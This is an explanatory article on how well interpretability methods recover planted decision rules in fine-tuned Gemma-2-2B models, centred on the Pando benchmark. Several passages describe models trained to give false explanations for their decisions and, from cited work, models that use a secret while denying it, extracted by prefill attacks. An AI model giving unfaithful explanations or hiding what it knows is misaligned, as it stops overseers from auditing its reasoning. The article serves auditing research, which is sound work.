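# Gradients, the logit lens, residual-stream readouts and sparse autoencoders compared as ways to find the inputs that control a language model's decision

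## What it means for an input to control a decision

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs. People use language models, the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Claude, to decide cases. The model receives a description with many facts in it, such as a loan application or a car advertisement, and answers yes or no. Usually only a few of the facts settle the answer, and one of the practical problems in interpretability is finding them, because anyone who has to check the model needs to know which they are.

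Asking a model for its reasons is easy, but the reasons it gives can differ from whatever drove the answer. White-box methods instead use the numbers the network computes between input and output. Some take gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the input. Others translate the model's intermediate state into words, as the logit lens does, or break that state into labelled components, as sparse autoencoders do. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) compared such methods on 720 models whose decision rules the researchers had planted. Only the gradient-based methods reliably helped an outside observer predict the models' decisions. All the methods had access to the same networks, so their different results need explaining, and much of the explanation depends on what it means for a fact to "matter".

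### One car, one rule

The car-buying task in *Pando* describes each car by ten fields. Five of them take one of two values: brand (Toyota or BMW), colour (black or white), drivetrain (front-wheel or all-wheel), interior (leather or cloth) and condition (new or used). The other five are numbers: year, horsepower, miles per gallon, seats and price. One of the language models follows the rule "yes if the car is used". It answers yes for a used white 2016 BMW with 450 horsepower, all-wheel drive, 17 miles per gallon, eight seats and a cloth interior, priced at 37,259 dollars.

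That answer doesn't show that the car's condition controlled the decision, because the brand or the cloth seats could explain it just as well. More examples narrow the choice, but some inputs will still match the decisions by coincidence. Another of these models decides on fuel economy alone, yet in a sample of ten decisions, the rule "yes if the car is from 2009 or earlier" matched eight and a rule about price matched seven.

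Intervening on one input at a time helps separate the inputs that cause a decision from those that merely coincide with it. In the BMW example, changing "used" to "new" while keeping the other nine fields fixed changes the answer from yes to no, but changing only BMW to Toyota leaves it at yes. A *decision-relevant input* is one that, in at least some cases, changes the model's decision when its value changes and the other inputs stay fixed. Zhong and colleagues test each field by drawing a new value for it 10,000 times while holding the other fields fixed, and they count the field as relevant if the output changes more than 1% of the time.

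The mathematics of yes/no functions has exact terms for what "in at least some cases" covers. In *Lectures on noise sensitivity and percolation* (2011), an input is *pivotal* for a particular combination of input values if flipping it changes the function's output. Its *influence* is the probability that it is pivotal when the combination is random. Under "yes if the car is used", condition is pivotal for every car and has influence 1, while the other nine fields have influence 0. Theorists call such a function a dictatorship. *Boolean PCSPs through the lens of Fourier Analysis* (2026) contrasts it with the function that outputs 1 if at least one of its $n$ inputs is 1. In that function, an input is pivotal only when all the others are 0, so each has influence $2^{1-n}$. With ten inputs, that is 1/512, or about 0.2%, so a test with a 1% cut-off would miss all ten even though the function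 depends on each of them.

The cut-off does not cause this problem in *Pando*, where a rule involves at most four fields. Suppose a rule uses four fields, each with two equally likely values. If a field matters at all, changing it changes the answer for at least one of the eight settings of the other three. A random redraw changes the field's value half the time, so it changes the answer at least one time in sixteen on average.

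Given this definition, intervening on the inputs without examining the model's internals works well when the input has ten separate fields and anyone may query the model freely. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of perturbation methods that do this by deleting a piece of the input and recording how far the probability of the output moves. These methods are harder to apply to ordinary text, which isn't divided into fields. Deleting words leaves sentences unlike those the model saw in training, and when facts interact, the number of combinations to try grows quickly. White-box methods try to extract the same information from inputs that the model has already processed. Bau Lab's *Week 7* course notes still treat deletion as the ground truth for checking the faster methods, and advise confirming any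 high score by changing the input in question.

### Presence, sensitivity and use

Three questions about a fact are easy to confuse:

- Is the fact represented inside the model?
- Is the output sensitive to it on this particular input?
- Does the rule use it anywhere?

For the rule "yes if the car is used", sensitivity and use coincide, because changing any car's condition would change the answer. They can differ when a rule has two fields, as in "yes if the car is used and costs less than 20,000 dollars". Under this rule, the used BMW at 37,259 dollars gets a no. Lowering its price below 20,000 dollars would turn the answer to yes, but changing its condition would do nothing, because the price already rules out a yes. For a new BMW at the same price, neither change alone would alter the answer, and somebody who tested only that car might conclude that the model ignores both facts.

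If changing a field changes the answer for even one car, the rule uses that field, but if the answer stays the same, the rule may still use the field for other cars. White-box methods generally describe one input at a time, which is a good reason to average their scores over several inputs before drawing conclusions about the rule.

A model can represent a fact without that fact affecting its decision. A language model trained on a lot of text about cars will represent that this one is white, since colour often helps predict the next word. Training the model to buy used cars need not remove that representation, even if colour has no effect on which cars it buys.

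### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *Pando* uses Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model with 26 layers. The model first splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. A field such as price may cover several tokens. Each token has an *embedding*, a list of $d$ numbers that the model looks up in a table.

The embedding is the starting value of a running vector at that token's position, and every layer adds something to it. This running vector is the *residual stream*. A layer makes its additions in two steps. Attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and then a small network called an MLP transforms the vector at each position separately. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, with $h_\ell$ for the residual stream after layer $\ell$ and $h'_\ell$ for its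 value between the two steps:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The model's answer depends on the vector at the last position, just after the words "Purchase Recommendation (yes/no):". The word "used" appears earlier in the text, so it can affect the answer only if attention in some layer carries information about it forward.

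After the last layer $L$, the model multiplies the final vector by its *output matrix* (also called the unembedding matrix), which holds one direction for every token in the vocabulary. The result is a score, or *logit*, for each possible next token. For a yes/no decision, the useful quantity is the *logit difference*, the score for "yes" minus the score for "no":

$$\Delta = \text{logit}_{\text{yes}} - \text{logit}_{\text{no}} = (w_{\text{yes}} - w_{\text{no}}) \cdot h_L$$

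Here $w_{\text{yes}}$ and $w_{\text{no}}$ are the output matrix's directions for the two words. If $\Delta$ is positive, the model favours yes. The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that acts roughly like multiplication by a constant for any one input. The final vector $h_L$ is the sum of the starting embedding and the output of every attention and MLP step, so $\Delta$ is also a sum, with one term for each. Only the part of $h_L$ that lies along $w_{\text{yes}} - w_{\text{no}}$ affects $\Delta$, so any information at right angles to that direction has no effect on the decision.

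The *gradient* of $\Delta$ with respect to a token's embedding $e_t$ is a list of $d$ slopes, one per number in the embedding. Adding a tiny change $\delta$ to the embedding changes $\Delta$ by approximately $\frac{\partial \Delta}{\partial e_t} \cdot \delta$. Computing gradients takes little compute, because one backward pass through the network gives the slopes for all tokens. Gradients measure sensitivity, but only to small changes. Replacing "used" with "new" changes the embedding by a large amount, so the slopes at "used" may not predict the resulting change in $\Delta$.

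Single coordinates of the residual stream are hard to interpret because one coordinate often responds to several unrelated concepts. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small, separate network that approximates an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary: $h \approx \sum_i z_i d_i$, where $d_i$ is a direction, called a *feature*, and $z_i$ is its strength. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total strength of the active features, so most of the $z_i$ end up at zero. People or other language models then look at the texts on which a feature is active and give it a label such as "describing condition". Neither penalty involves the yes/no decision, so a feature can be accurate and well labelled but have no effect on the answer.

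### A readable fact that makes no difference

Suppose a model's final vector has two coordinates. The first is 1 for a used car and −1 for a new one, and the second is 1 for a white car and −1 for a black one. Let $w_{\text{yes}} - w_{\text{no}}$ be $(4, 0)$.

| Condition | Colour | Final vector | Logit difference | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| used | white | (1, 1) | 4 | yes |
| used | black | (1, −1) | 4 | yes |
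| new | white | (−1, 1) | −4 | no |
| new | black | (−1, −1) | −4 | no |

The second coordinate is enough to tell the car's colour every time. A *probe*, a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to see what they can recover from them, would score 100%. But setting that coordinate to zero or flipping its sign doesn't change any entry in the last two columns.

If the output direction is changed to $(0, 4)$, colour alone determines the decision and condition has no effect, although the four final vectors are unchanged. Inspecting these vectors alone cannot distinguish the two models, because the models differ only in what happens to the vectors afterwards. The gradient of $\Delta$ with respect to the final vector can distinguish them because it takes that later step into account. It is $(4, 0)$ in the first model and $(0, 4)$ in the second.

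Something similar happens in the real car model. Zhong and colleagues list SAE features with car-related labels that were active on the used BMW. The list includes features for condition, car models, vehicle safety and the BMW brand, although brand plays no part in this model's rule. An observer cannot tell from such a list whether a feature is active because a field is present or because the field matters. The paper calls the first kind of information "task representation" and the second "decision computation".

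Experiments with much tighter control also show that information can be present in a model without being used. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers to close nested brackets in the right order. Probes could recover from the residual stream roughly how many brackets were open at each point. On the harder versions of the task, deleting the directions that carried this count did not lower accuracy. Blocking the single attention link from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket cut accuracy on widely separated pairs by about 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link cut it by 1.4 points.

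The model may still have used the bracket count. When Sharma and colleagues intervened inside the attention computation, they found signs that the count helped direct attention to the right place. Deleting a fact at one point in a network only tests whether the network uses it from that point on. Barez and colleagues add that the model may hold a second copy elsewhere, in which case its behaviour survives the deletion even though it does use the fact.

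These bracket models are tiny, but larger models show the gap too. In one hard setting in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer identified the correct answer in 74% of the trials where the model answered incorrectly, compared with about 2% for guessing. The size of the gap also depends on the model. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), the directions that encode a word's category also steered the output fairly well in two Llama models, but often only weakly in Qwen3 14B, where the category was still reasonably easy to read.

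A model's decision can also depend on activations from which probes recover little. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the middle layers, swapping in activations from another image at the objects' positions flipped the predicted count, although probes recovered little about the count there. In the final layer, probes read the count well from those positions, but swapping the activations had no effect. A poor probe score is therefore weak evidence that a fact is irrelevant. The model may also use a fact in a different place from where it is easiest to read. *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026) found that the attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention step) that best encoded a text's time horizon were almost entirely different from the heads that used this information.

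### Two meanings of depth

*Network depth* is the number of layers in the model. *Rule depth*, written $d$, is a property of the decision rule and is unrelated to the number of layers.

The planted rules are decision trees. A tree tests one field, then applies another test that depends on the result, and so on until it reaches a yes or a no. Rule depth is the number of fields tested along each path, and it ranges from 1 to 4. "Yes if the car is used" has rule depth 1. In general, a tree's depth can differ from its number of relevant fields. A tree might check condition first, then price for used cars and horsepower for new ones, so it tests two fields per car but three in all. Zhong and colleagues rule this out by building complete trees, in which every path tests the same $d$ fields once each, though possibly in a different order, so rule depth equals the number of decision-relevant fields.

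The number of questions in the tree grows much faster than the number of fields. A complete tree of depth $d$ has $2^d - 1$ branching points, so a rule with four fields has 15, and each one that tests a numeric field can have its own threshold. An observer may find all four fields and still predict the answers badly. The model uses all 26 layers to process a car whether the rule tests one field or four, so network size can't explain why a method does worse on deeper rules.

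## The Pando experiment: hidden rules with a known answer

To test whether a method finds the decision-relevant fields, researchers must already know which fields those are, and nobody knows this for an ordinary language model. Researchers therefore build *model organisms*, models trained to behave in a known way, and check whether a method can recover that behaviour. In *Pando*, the behaviour is a yes/no rule.

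### Planting the rules

Zhong and colleagues made each rule by drawing a random decision tree. For a complete tree of depth $d$, they picked $d$ of the ten fields at random. Numeric fields split at about the median, so roughly half of all possible cars fall on each side of a threshold. The answers at the ends of the branches are also random, but between 40% and 60% of them must be yes. Without that constraint, an observer could do well on some models by always guessing the same answer.

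Buying a car is one of three scenarios. In another, the model recommends films based on facts such as genre, language, running time, budget and cast size. In the third, it decides whether a request violates a policy. The fields there include the level of oversight, whether logging is on, the user's trust score and the estimated risk. Both scenarios have the same mix of two-valued and numeric fields as the car task, so the same kinds of tree fit all three.

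The researchers trained a rule into a model using *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation), an efficient form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to some of them. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices, here with an inner dimension of 8. The corrections apply only to the attention layers' query matrices, which help determine which earlier positions a token draws on, and value matrices, which determine what it takes from them. The MLP weights stay the same, so the new rule has to work through changes in how attention moves information between positions.

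The researchers trained each model for one pass over 100,000 examples. These examples used about 1,000 sentence templates and 600 ways of asking for the decision. The test uses one fixed wording that matches none of the templates. The researchers kept a model only if its decisions matched its rule on more than 95% of 2,000 fresh inputs. Around nine in ten passed, and they retrained the others from a new random seed.

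Putting the rule in the prompt would have been much easier, but a method could then have succeeded by detecting the text of the rule. Gemma-2-2B was a practical choice because it is quick to train and other researchers had already published sparse autoencoders and circuit-tracing tools for it.

### The elicitation confounder

Suppose a white-box tool helps an investigator discover that a model buys only used cars. The tool may have extracted information that was available nowhere else, or the right prompt might have revealed the same thing. In the second case, the investigator would credit the tool for a discovery that didn't require it. Zhong and colleagues call this problem the *elicitation confounder*, where elicitation means getting information out of a model through prompts alone.

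Prompting often works well enough to make this a real worry. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a secret, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. One of the most effective ways to extract the secret was the *prefill attack*, which starts the model's reply with words like "My secret is:" and lets it continue. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders also helped, but less. *AuditBench* (2026), a test on models with hidden behaviours, likewise found that tools that read activations did worse than the best prompting tools. But the comparison was uneven. Zhong and colleagues point out that one of the prompting tools had a large budget, while the sparse autoencoder's results came from a fixed set of 50 prompts.

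*Pando* removes that unevenness by giving every method the same ten inputs. It also controls how informative the model's own explanations are. For example, a policy model's rule might involve oversight, logging and risk. In the *faithful* setup, the researchers trained such a model to follow its answer with the true reason, such as "yes, because oversight is low, logging is off and the risk is above 70". In the *no-explanation* setup, they trained it on yes/no answers alone. In the *unfaithful* setup, they drew a second tree of the same depth from fields that the real rule ignores. They then trained the model to give the correct answer with a reason from the second tree, for instance that the user is unauthorised, the request is complex and the trust score is low.

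The 720 models cover three explanation setups, three scenarios and four rule depths, with 20 models for each of the 36 combinations.

### From ten examples to ninety predictions

The test for each model uses 100 inputs, half with the answer yes and half with no, and the model follows its rule on all of them. Zhong and colleagues pick ten at random and show them, with the model's answers, to GPT-5.1, a much larger language model from OpenAI. GPT-5.1 also receives one interpretability method's readout for the same ten inputs. It then writes its guess at the small model's rule in ordinary language.

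A second model, GPT-4.1, applies the written rule to the remaining 90 inputs one at a time. It receives only the rule and the input, so the readout can help only by improving the written rule. *Held-out accuracy* is the share of those 90 predictions that match the small model's decisions. Guessing would score about 50%. Every method is compared with the *examples-only baseline*, in which GPT-5.1 gets the ten examples and no readout.

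Accuracy mixes two achievements, finding the right fields and getting the thresholds and combinations right. *Field F1* isolates the first. A program searches the written rule for field names and compares them with the decision-relevant fields. Precision $P$ is the share of the named fields that belong to the rule, recall $R$ is the share of the rule's fields that GPT-5.1 named, and

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

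One of the car models bases its decisions on colour, horsepower and drivetrain. In one run with gradient-based scores, GPT-5.1 wrote that the answer is yes exactly when the car is white and has front-wheel drive. Both named fields are correct, so precision is 1, but horsepower is missing, so recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.8. The rule correctly predicted 75% of the held-out decisions.

The readouts come from six white-box methods:

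- Gradient saliency measures how sensitive the logit difference is to each token.
- RelP (relevance patching) does the same with a modified backward pass.
- The logit lens turns the residual stream at each layer into a list of favoured next words.
- Residual-token similarity lists the words whose embeddings lie closest to the residual stream.
- SAE gradients list the sparse-autoencoder features with the largest estimated effect on the decision.
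- Circuit tracing draws a graph of features leading from the input to the answer.

These outputs are not equally easy to use. The gradient methods supply one importance score per field, and GPT-5.1's prompt includes the hint that higher-scoring fields are more likely to be in the rule. The logit lens supplies 50 words for each of 26 layers, and the circuit graphs run to about 200,000 tokens even after the researchers filtered and shortened them. A poor result could therefore mean that GPT-5.1 failed to find the useful part. Zhong and colleagues tried to correct for this with a variant of the logit lens that also lists a score for each field's name at every layer. On the car and film models without explanations, the variant reached 73.3%, compared with 73.7% for the ordinary version.

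### How much a readout can add

The elicitation confounder has a mathematical form. Let $D$ be the ten labelled examples, $V$ any explanation the model has given, $W$ the readout, $X$ a new input and $Y$ the model's answer to it. Let $a$ be the accuracy of the best possible predictor that knows $D$, $V$ and $X$, and $a_W$ the accuracy of the best one that also has the readout. Zhong and colleagues prove that

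$$0 \le a_W - a \le \sqrt{\frac{I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)}{2}}.$$

The term $I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)$ is the *conditional mutual information*. It measures how much, on average, the readout reduces uncertainty about the answer for someone who already has the examples, the explanation and the new input.

The left-hand inequality holds because a predictor can always ignore the readout. For the right-hand one, let $\eta$ be the probability of a yes given $D$, $V$ and $X$, and let $\eta'$ be the probability given the readout as well. The best guess is the more likely answer, which is correct with probability $\frac{1}{2} + |\eta - \frac{1}{2}|$ without the readout. The readout therefore raises accuracy by the average of $|\eta' - \frac{1}{2}| - |\eta - \frac{1}{2}|$, which is at most the average of $|\eta' - \eta|$, the amount by which the readout changes the probability of a yes.

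A standard result called Pinsker's inequality then bounds the size of each move:

$$|\eta' - \eta| \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}},$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new distribution over yes and no lies from the old one. The average of this divergence over all readouts and inputs is exactly the conditional mutual information. Since the average of a set of square roots is never more than the square root of their average, the bound follows.

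The bound matters mostly when the information is close to zero. If a faithful explanation already states the whole rule, the readout can add nothing, however accurately it describes the network. When there is more information, the bound gives little indication of how big a gain to expect. An accuracy gain of 4.7 percentage points needs at least 0.0044 nats (0.0064 bits) of information per prediction, while a full bit would allow a gain of 59 points, more than the 50 points between guessing and perfect accuracy.

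The theorem concerns the best possible predictor, but the experiment uses GPT-5.1, which falls short of that. A readout with no new information could still help GPT-5.1 by pointing to a pattern in the ten examples that it would otherwise have missed. A rise in GPT-5.1's accuracy is therefore evidence that a readout is useful, but weaker evidence that it contains information the examples lack.

### Average results

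Each figure below is an average over 240 models, in per cent. "None", "true" and "false" stand for the no-explanation, faithful and unfaithful setups.

| Method | Accuracy, none | Accuracy, true | Accuracy, false | Field F1, none | Field F1, true | Field F1, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 | 78.4 | 75.7 | 75.6 |
| Gradient saliency | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 | 73.6 | 71.4 | 73.7 |
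| SAE gradients | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 | 63.2 | 58.2 | 64.7 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 | 62.1 | 60.4 | 65.1 |
| Residual-token similarity | 74.6 | 73.5 | 75.1 | 62.4 | 61.6 | 63.4 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 | 60.2 | 57.0 | 65.6 |
| Examples only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 | 61.6 | 60.1 | 64.2 |
| Prefill | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 | 65.7 | 80.5 | 56.2 |
| Tree vote | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 | 68.0 | 66.6 | 70.7 |
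| Nearest neighbour | 65.1 | 64.7 | 66.0 | – | – | – |

Scores should be compared only within a column, because each setup has its own models with their own random trees. For example, the examples-only baseline scores two points lower in the faithful column than in the others, although it never sees an explanation. The project's website shows slightly higher accuracies, such as 81.7% for RelP, which match the results of counting the ten examples GPT-5.1 has already seen as correct predictions.

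Among the white-box methods, only RelP and gradient saliency clearly improve on the baseline. Without explanations, they add 4.7 and 2.9 points of accuracy. The other four are never more than half a point above the baseline. Zhong and colleagues say these four stay within about one point of it. That is true of most of them, but circuit tracing falls 1.7 points below the baseline without explanations and 2.3 points below it with faithful ones. Adding a large, detailed readout can apparently make GPT-5.1's rules a little worse.

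The 90% confidence intervals for accuracy extend about two points in each direction. Without explanations, RelP's interval (77.6 to 81.8) is entirely above the baseline's (72.7 to 77.3), while gradient saliency's (75.7 to 80.1) overlaps it. This overlap understates the evidence for gradient saliency. Much of the spread comes from some rules being harder than others, and every method is tested on the same models with the same ten examples, so comparing methods model by model would be more precise.

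GPT-5.1 is another source of noise. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) ran the RelP agent five times on a single model with a three-field rule. The agent wrote a different rule each time, with accuracies from 47% to 87%. On a model with a one-field rule, all five runs were perfect. A single model's score is close to meaningless when its rule is complicated, so only the averages are worth comparing.

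The gradient methods improve field F1 much more than accuracy. Without explanations, RelP's field F1 is 16.8 points above the baseline's. Its precision is 89.6%, against 69.0% for the baseline, and its recall is 74.2%, against 59.3%, so RelP helps GPT-5.1 leave out irrelevant fields even more than it helps the model find relevant ones. Accuracy rises less because a rule with the right fields can still have the wrong thresholds, and this problem grows with rule depth.

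### Prefill and tree voting

The prefill baseline tests how far prompting alone can go. It starts the small model's reply with the answer it gave and the word "because", lets the model produce ten more tokens, and passes these to GPT-5.1 along with the examples. When the explanations are faithful, this reaches 81.8%, the highest accuracy in the table. The score may be limited partly because ten tokens are few for a rule with four conditions. RelP reaches 79.4% in the same setup, so an investigator who could get the model to explain itself honestly would have little use for gradients.

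When models are trained to give false explanations, prefill drops to 73.1%, below what GPT-5.1 scores with no explanation. Prefill also names the decoy fields 21.8% of the time, compared with the 15.2% expected if errors were spread evenly over the irrelevant fields. RelP names them 5.7% of the time, compared with an expected 5.1%, a difference that could easily be chance. Training a model to cite the wrong fields evidently did not lead RelP to identify those fields as important.

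Even in the no-explanation setup, prefill does 1.4 points better than examples alone. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge in a later account of the work that a model trained on bare answers can still sometimes describe its rule when asked. The setup therefore reduces the elicitation confounder but doesn't fully remove it. The unfaithful setup is the cleaner test in this respect, and the gradient methods still beat the baseline there, by 3.7 and 2.6 points.

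Tree voting uses only the ten labelled examples, without a language model or readout. A program generates 200,000 random decision trees of depth 1 to 4, discards every tree that gets any of the examples wrong, and has the remaining trees vote on each new input. If fewer than five trees remain, the program predicts the more common answer among the ten examples. To compute the method's field F1, Zhong and colleagues count a field as named if the remaining trees use it more often than the average field.

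From ten examples, tree voting reaches 77.1% accuracy without explanations, less than a point behind gradient saliency. With false explanations it reaches 78.5%, which beats gradient saliency and nearly matches RelP. Tree voting has an advantage because it assumes, correctly, that the rule is a small decision tree, while GPT-5.1 isn't told this. Still, the result shows that the ten examples contain more information about the rule than GPT-5.1 extracts on its own. Gradients may therefore improve accuracy partly by steering GPT-5.1 towards patterns the examples already support.

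The evidence that gradients add new information is stronger for naming fields. RelP beats tree voting on field F1 in every setup, by 4.9 to 10.4 points, and gradient saliency beats tree voting by 3.0 to 5.6 points. The nearest-neighbour baseline, which copies the answer of the most similar example, scores about 65%, because overall similarity is a poor guide when only a few fields affect the decision.

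### Measuring the scores directly

All of these results depend on how GPT-5.1 interprets a readout. To study the readouts directly, Zhong and colleagues used the 80 car models in the no-explanation setup and reduced each method's output to one number per field for each example. They then examined what makes those numbers high or low.

How they built the numbers affects what the answers mean:

- For gradient saliency and RelP, a field's score is the sum of the scores of its tokens.
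- For the logit lens, it is the average logit that the lens assigns to the field's name, such as "brand" or "price".
- For sparse autoencoders, it comes from the text of the feature labels. A field's score counts the active features whose label mentions the field, or adds up their activations.

A feature that drove the decision but had a vague or missing label would add nothing to the SAE score. One of the strongest features in the SAE readout for the used BMW has no description. A low SAE result can thus reflect poor labels as well as poor features. The logit-lens score has a similar weakness, because it counts a field only if the field's name appears in the lens's output. Residual-token similarity and circuit tracing have no scores of this kind, only end-to-end results.

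The *variance decomposition* splits the variation in a method's scores among three possible sources. The first is *field identity*, since some fields may get high scores in every model, whatever the rule. The second is *field value*, since "used" may score higher than "new". The third is *membership in the rule*, which is what an investigator wants to know. The decomposition adds these sources to a statistical model in that order and measures how much more of the variance each one explains. The results, $R^2_{\text{field}}$, $\Delta R^2_{+\text{value}}$ and $\Delta R^2_{+\text{in-rule}}$, are shares between 0 and 1. The analysis covers only the five fields with two possible values.

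To illustrate what the decomposition detects, suppose model A decides by the condition field and model B by the colour field, and two methods score both fields in both models.

| | Model A: condition | Model A: colour | Model B: condition | Model B: colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1 | 10 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Method 2 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 10 |

Both methods produce two tens and two twos, so their scores vary equally. Method 1 always gives the condition field the higher score, so field identity explains all of the variance in its scores and membership explains none. For method 2, membership explains all of the variance and field identity explains none. Method 1 is right about model A only by luck, but the two methods would look equally good if tested on that model alone.

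Membership enters last, so its share includes only the variance that the other two sources leave unexplained. This order should reduce its share only slightly, because *Pando* drew the fields of each rule at random and no field is much more likely than another to be in a rule.

The other diagnostic, the *per-field AUC*, covers all ten fields one at a time. AUC stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, but it has a simpler meaning here. Pick an example at random from a model whose rule uses price, and another from a model whose rule doesn't. The AUC for price is the probability that the first has the higher price score, with ties counting half:

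$$\text{AUC}_j = \Pr(s_j^{\text{in}} > s_j^{\text{out}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(s_j^{\text{in}} = s_j^{\text{out}}).$$

Here $s_j^{\text{in}}$ is the score of field $j$ in a model whose rule includes it, and $s_j^{\text{out}}$ is its score in a model whose rule does not. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is chance, and a value below 0.5 means the field tends to score lower when the rule includes it. In the invented example, method 1 has an AUC of 0.5 for both fields and method 2 has an AUC of 1.

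The AUC compares each field only with itself, so it doesn't penalise a method for always scoring price higher than colour. But for an investigator with a single model, an irrelevant field that usually scores high can outrank a relevant field with a low score, even if both fields have a high AUC. The variance decomposition detects this problem because it measures how much scores differ between fields for reasons unrelated to the rule. Together, the diagnostics sharply separate the two gradient methods from the logit lens and the SAE methods.

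### Other scenarios, wordings and prompts

Zhong and colleagues trained two more sets of car models to see whether the results depend on how the training text is written. They trained and tested one set on the same fixed sentence, and the other on a plain list of field names and values. The table gives accuracies for models without explanations, with the main models in the first three columns and the additional ones in the last two.

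| | Car | Film | Policy | Car, fixed sentence | Car, plain list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 80.6 | 77.0 | 81.4 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| Gradient saliency | 76.7 | 76.3 | 80.5 | 74.7 | 77.9 |
| Best other white-box method | 75.2 | 73.9 | 76.4 | 74.1 | 71.9 |
| Examples only | 74.4 | 73.6 | 76.8 | 74.2 | 71.6 |

The gradient methods come first in every column, but the size of their lead varies. RelP beats examples alone by 2.2 to 6.2 points. Gradient saliency beats them by half a point for the fixed sentence and by 6.3 points for the plain list, where it overtakes RelP. The gap between the gradient methods and the rest therefore seems robust, but a precise figure like 4.7 points does not. The order of the methods also stays much the same when GPT-5.1 gets anywhere from 3 to 50 examples.

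Narrow training might have put the other methods at a disadvantage. The published sparse autoencoders describe Gemma as it was before the fine-tuning, and training on 100,000 car advertisements could have shifted its activations away from what they describe. Zhong and colleagues checked this by mixing one part of general text into every four parts of car data, on rules with up to three fields. They conclude that the mixing made no significant difference, which seems right for SAE gradients but is less clear for the logit lens. With ordinary web text mixed in, the lens reached 82.8%, against 78.4% for examples alone. That 4.4-point lead comes from 60 models and could be chance, but it is a reason to be careful about attributing the lens's weak results to the method rather than the training. Wang and colleagues later examined the question on retrained versions of these models.

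The researchers also tested whether better prompts would help the weaker readouts. They tried several ways of choosing which SAE features to show, and on the car and film models all of them scored within about two points of the baseline. They also gave the problem to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which spent about 25 hours and 600 dollars trying 78 versions of the pipeline, starting from a combination of gradients and prefill. Its best version scored 82.7% on the car models, compared with 80.7% for RelP, and its lead was smaller on the other scenarios. The improvements came from RelP, from a program that proposed simple candidate rules, and from clearer instructions to GPT-5.1. The versions that used SAE features, attention weights or the logit lens were all discarded. Because the search started with gradients, it mostly shows that the other readouts add little to them.

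### What the setting leaves out

Gemma-2-2B is a small model, and the planted rules are simpler than most that a company would care about. The trees are *axis-aligned*, meaning that each test looks at only one field. They would need many tests to approximate a rule that weighed price against age, such as "yes if the car costs less than 2,000 dollars for each year it has left". The relevant facts also appear in the text as separate words and numbers. This suits gradient saliency and RelP, which add up token scores, so Zhong and colleagues say they trust their negative results more than their positive ones. If an applicant's reliability showed only in the tone of a long letter, there would be no particular tokens stating it whose scores these methods could add up.

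The negative results have limits too, because the setting is easy mainly for methods that score input tokens. This weakens Zhong and colleagues' argument that methods which fail in such an easy setting are unlikely to succeed in a harder one. The researchers also did not adapt the logit lens, the sparse autoencoders or the circuit tracer to the fine-tuned models, partly because of the resources required and partly because training an autoencoder on the car data might have leaked extra examples. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders did help Cywiński and colleagues uncover secrets. Those secrets were facts or words inside the model, which a readout of represented concepts is well suited to finding, whereas a decision rule depends on how the model uses its concepts.

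Later evidence from behaviours that nobody planted is consistent with the negative results. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found that sparse autoencoders and two other tools for reading activations did not help an AI agent predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. They did not test gradients.

Finally, the ten examples are random, and the investigator may not choose more. Random examples almost never differ in just one field, so the investigator cannot test the effect of changing a single field, although eleven queries would be enough to test all ten fields on one car. The gains from gradients therefore apply to someone who has a handful of past decisions and access to the model's internals but cannot run new cases.

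## Gradient saliency

Gradient saliency is the simplest white-box method in *Pando*, and only RelP performs better there. In *Jacobian Scopes* (2026), Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues trace it to image classifiers, where researchers measured how strongly each pixel affected the score of the predicted class. In a language model, the numbers in the token embeddings take the place of the pixels.

### From slopes to field scores

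For each token $t$ in the description of a car $x$, Zhong and colleagues compute the gradient of the logit difference $\Delta$ with respect to the token's embedding $e_t$. The token's score is the length of that gradient vector, its *L2 norm*, which is the square root of the sum of the squared slopes:

$$s_t(x) = \left\lVert \frac{\partial \Delta(x)}{\partial e_t} \right\rVert_2$$

They then add up the scores of the tokens that belong to a field and average the sums over the ten cars. With $T_j(x)$ for the tokens of field $j$, the field's score is

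$$S_j = \frac{1}{10} \sum_{i=1}^{10} \; \sum_{t \in T_j(x_i)} s_t(x_i).$$

GPT-5.1 receives the token scores and field sums for each car as well as these averages.

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers and the gradient at "used" were $(3, 4)$. The token's score would be the gradient's length, $\sqrt{9 + 16} = 5$. A small push $\delta$ to the embedding changes $\Delta$ by about $(3,4) \cdot \delta$, and for a push of fixed size the change is greatest when $\delta$ points the same way as the gradient. The norm therefore measures the largest effect that a small push of a given size could have in any direction, as Liu and colleagues prove.

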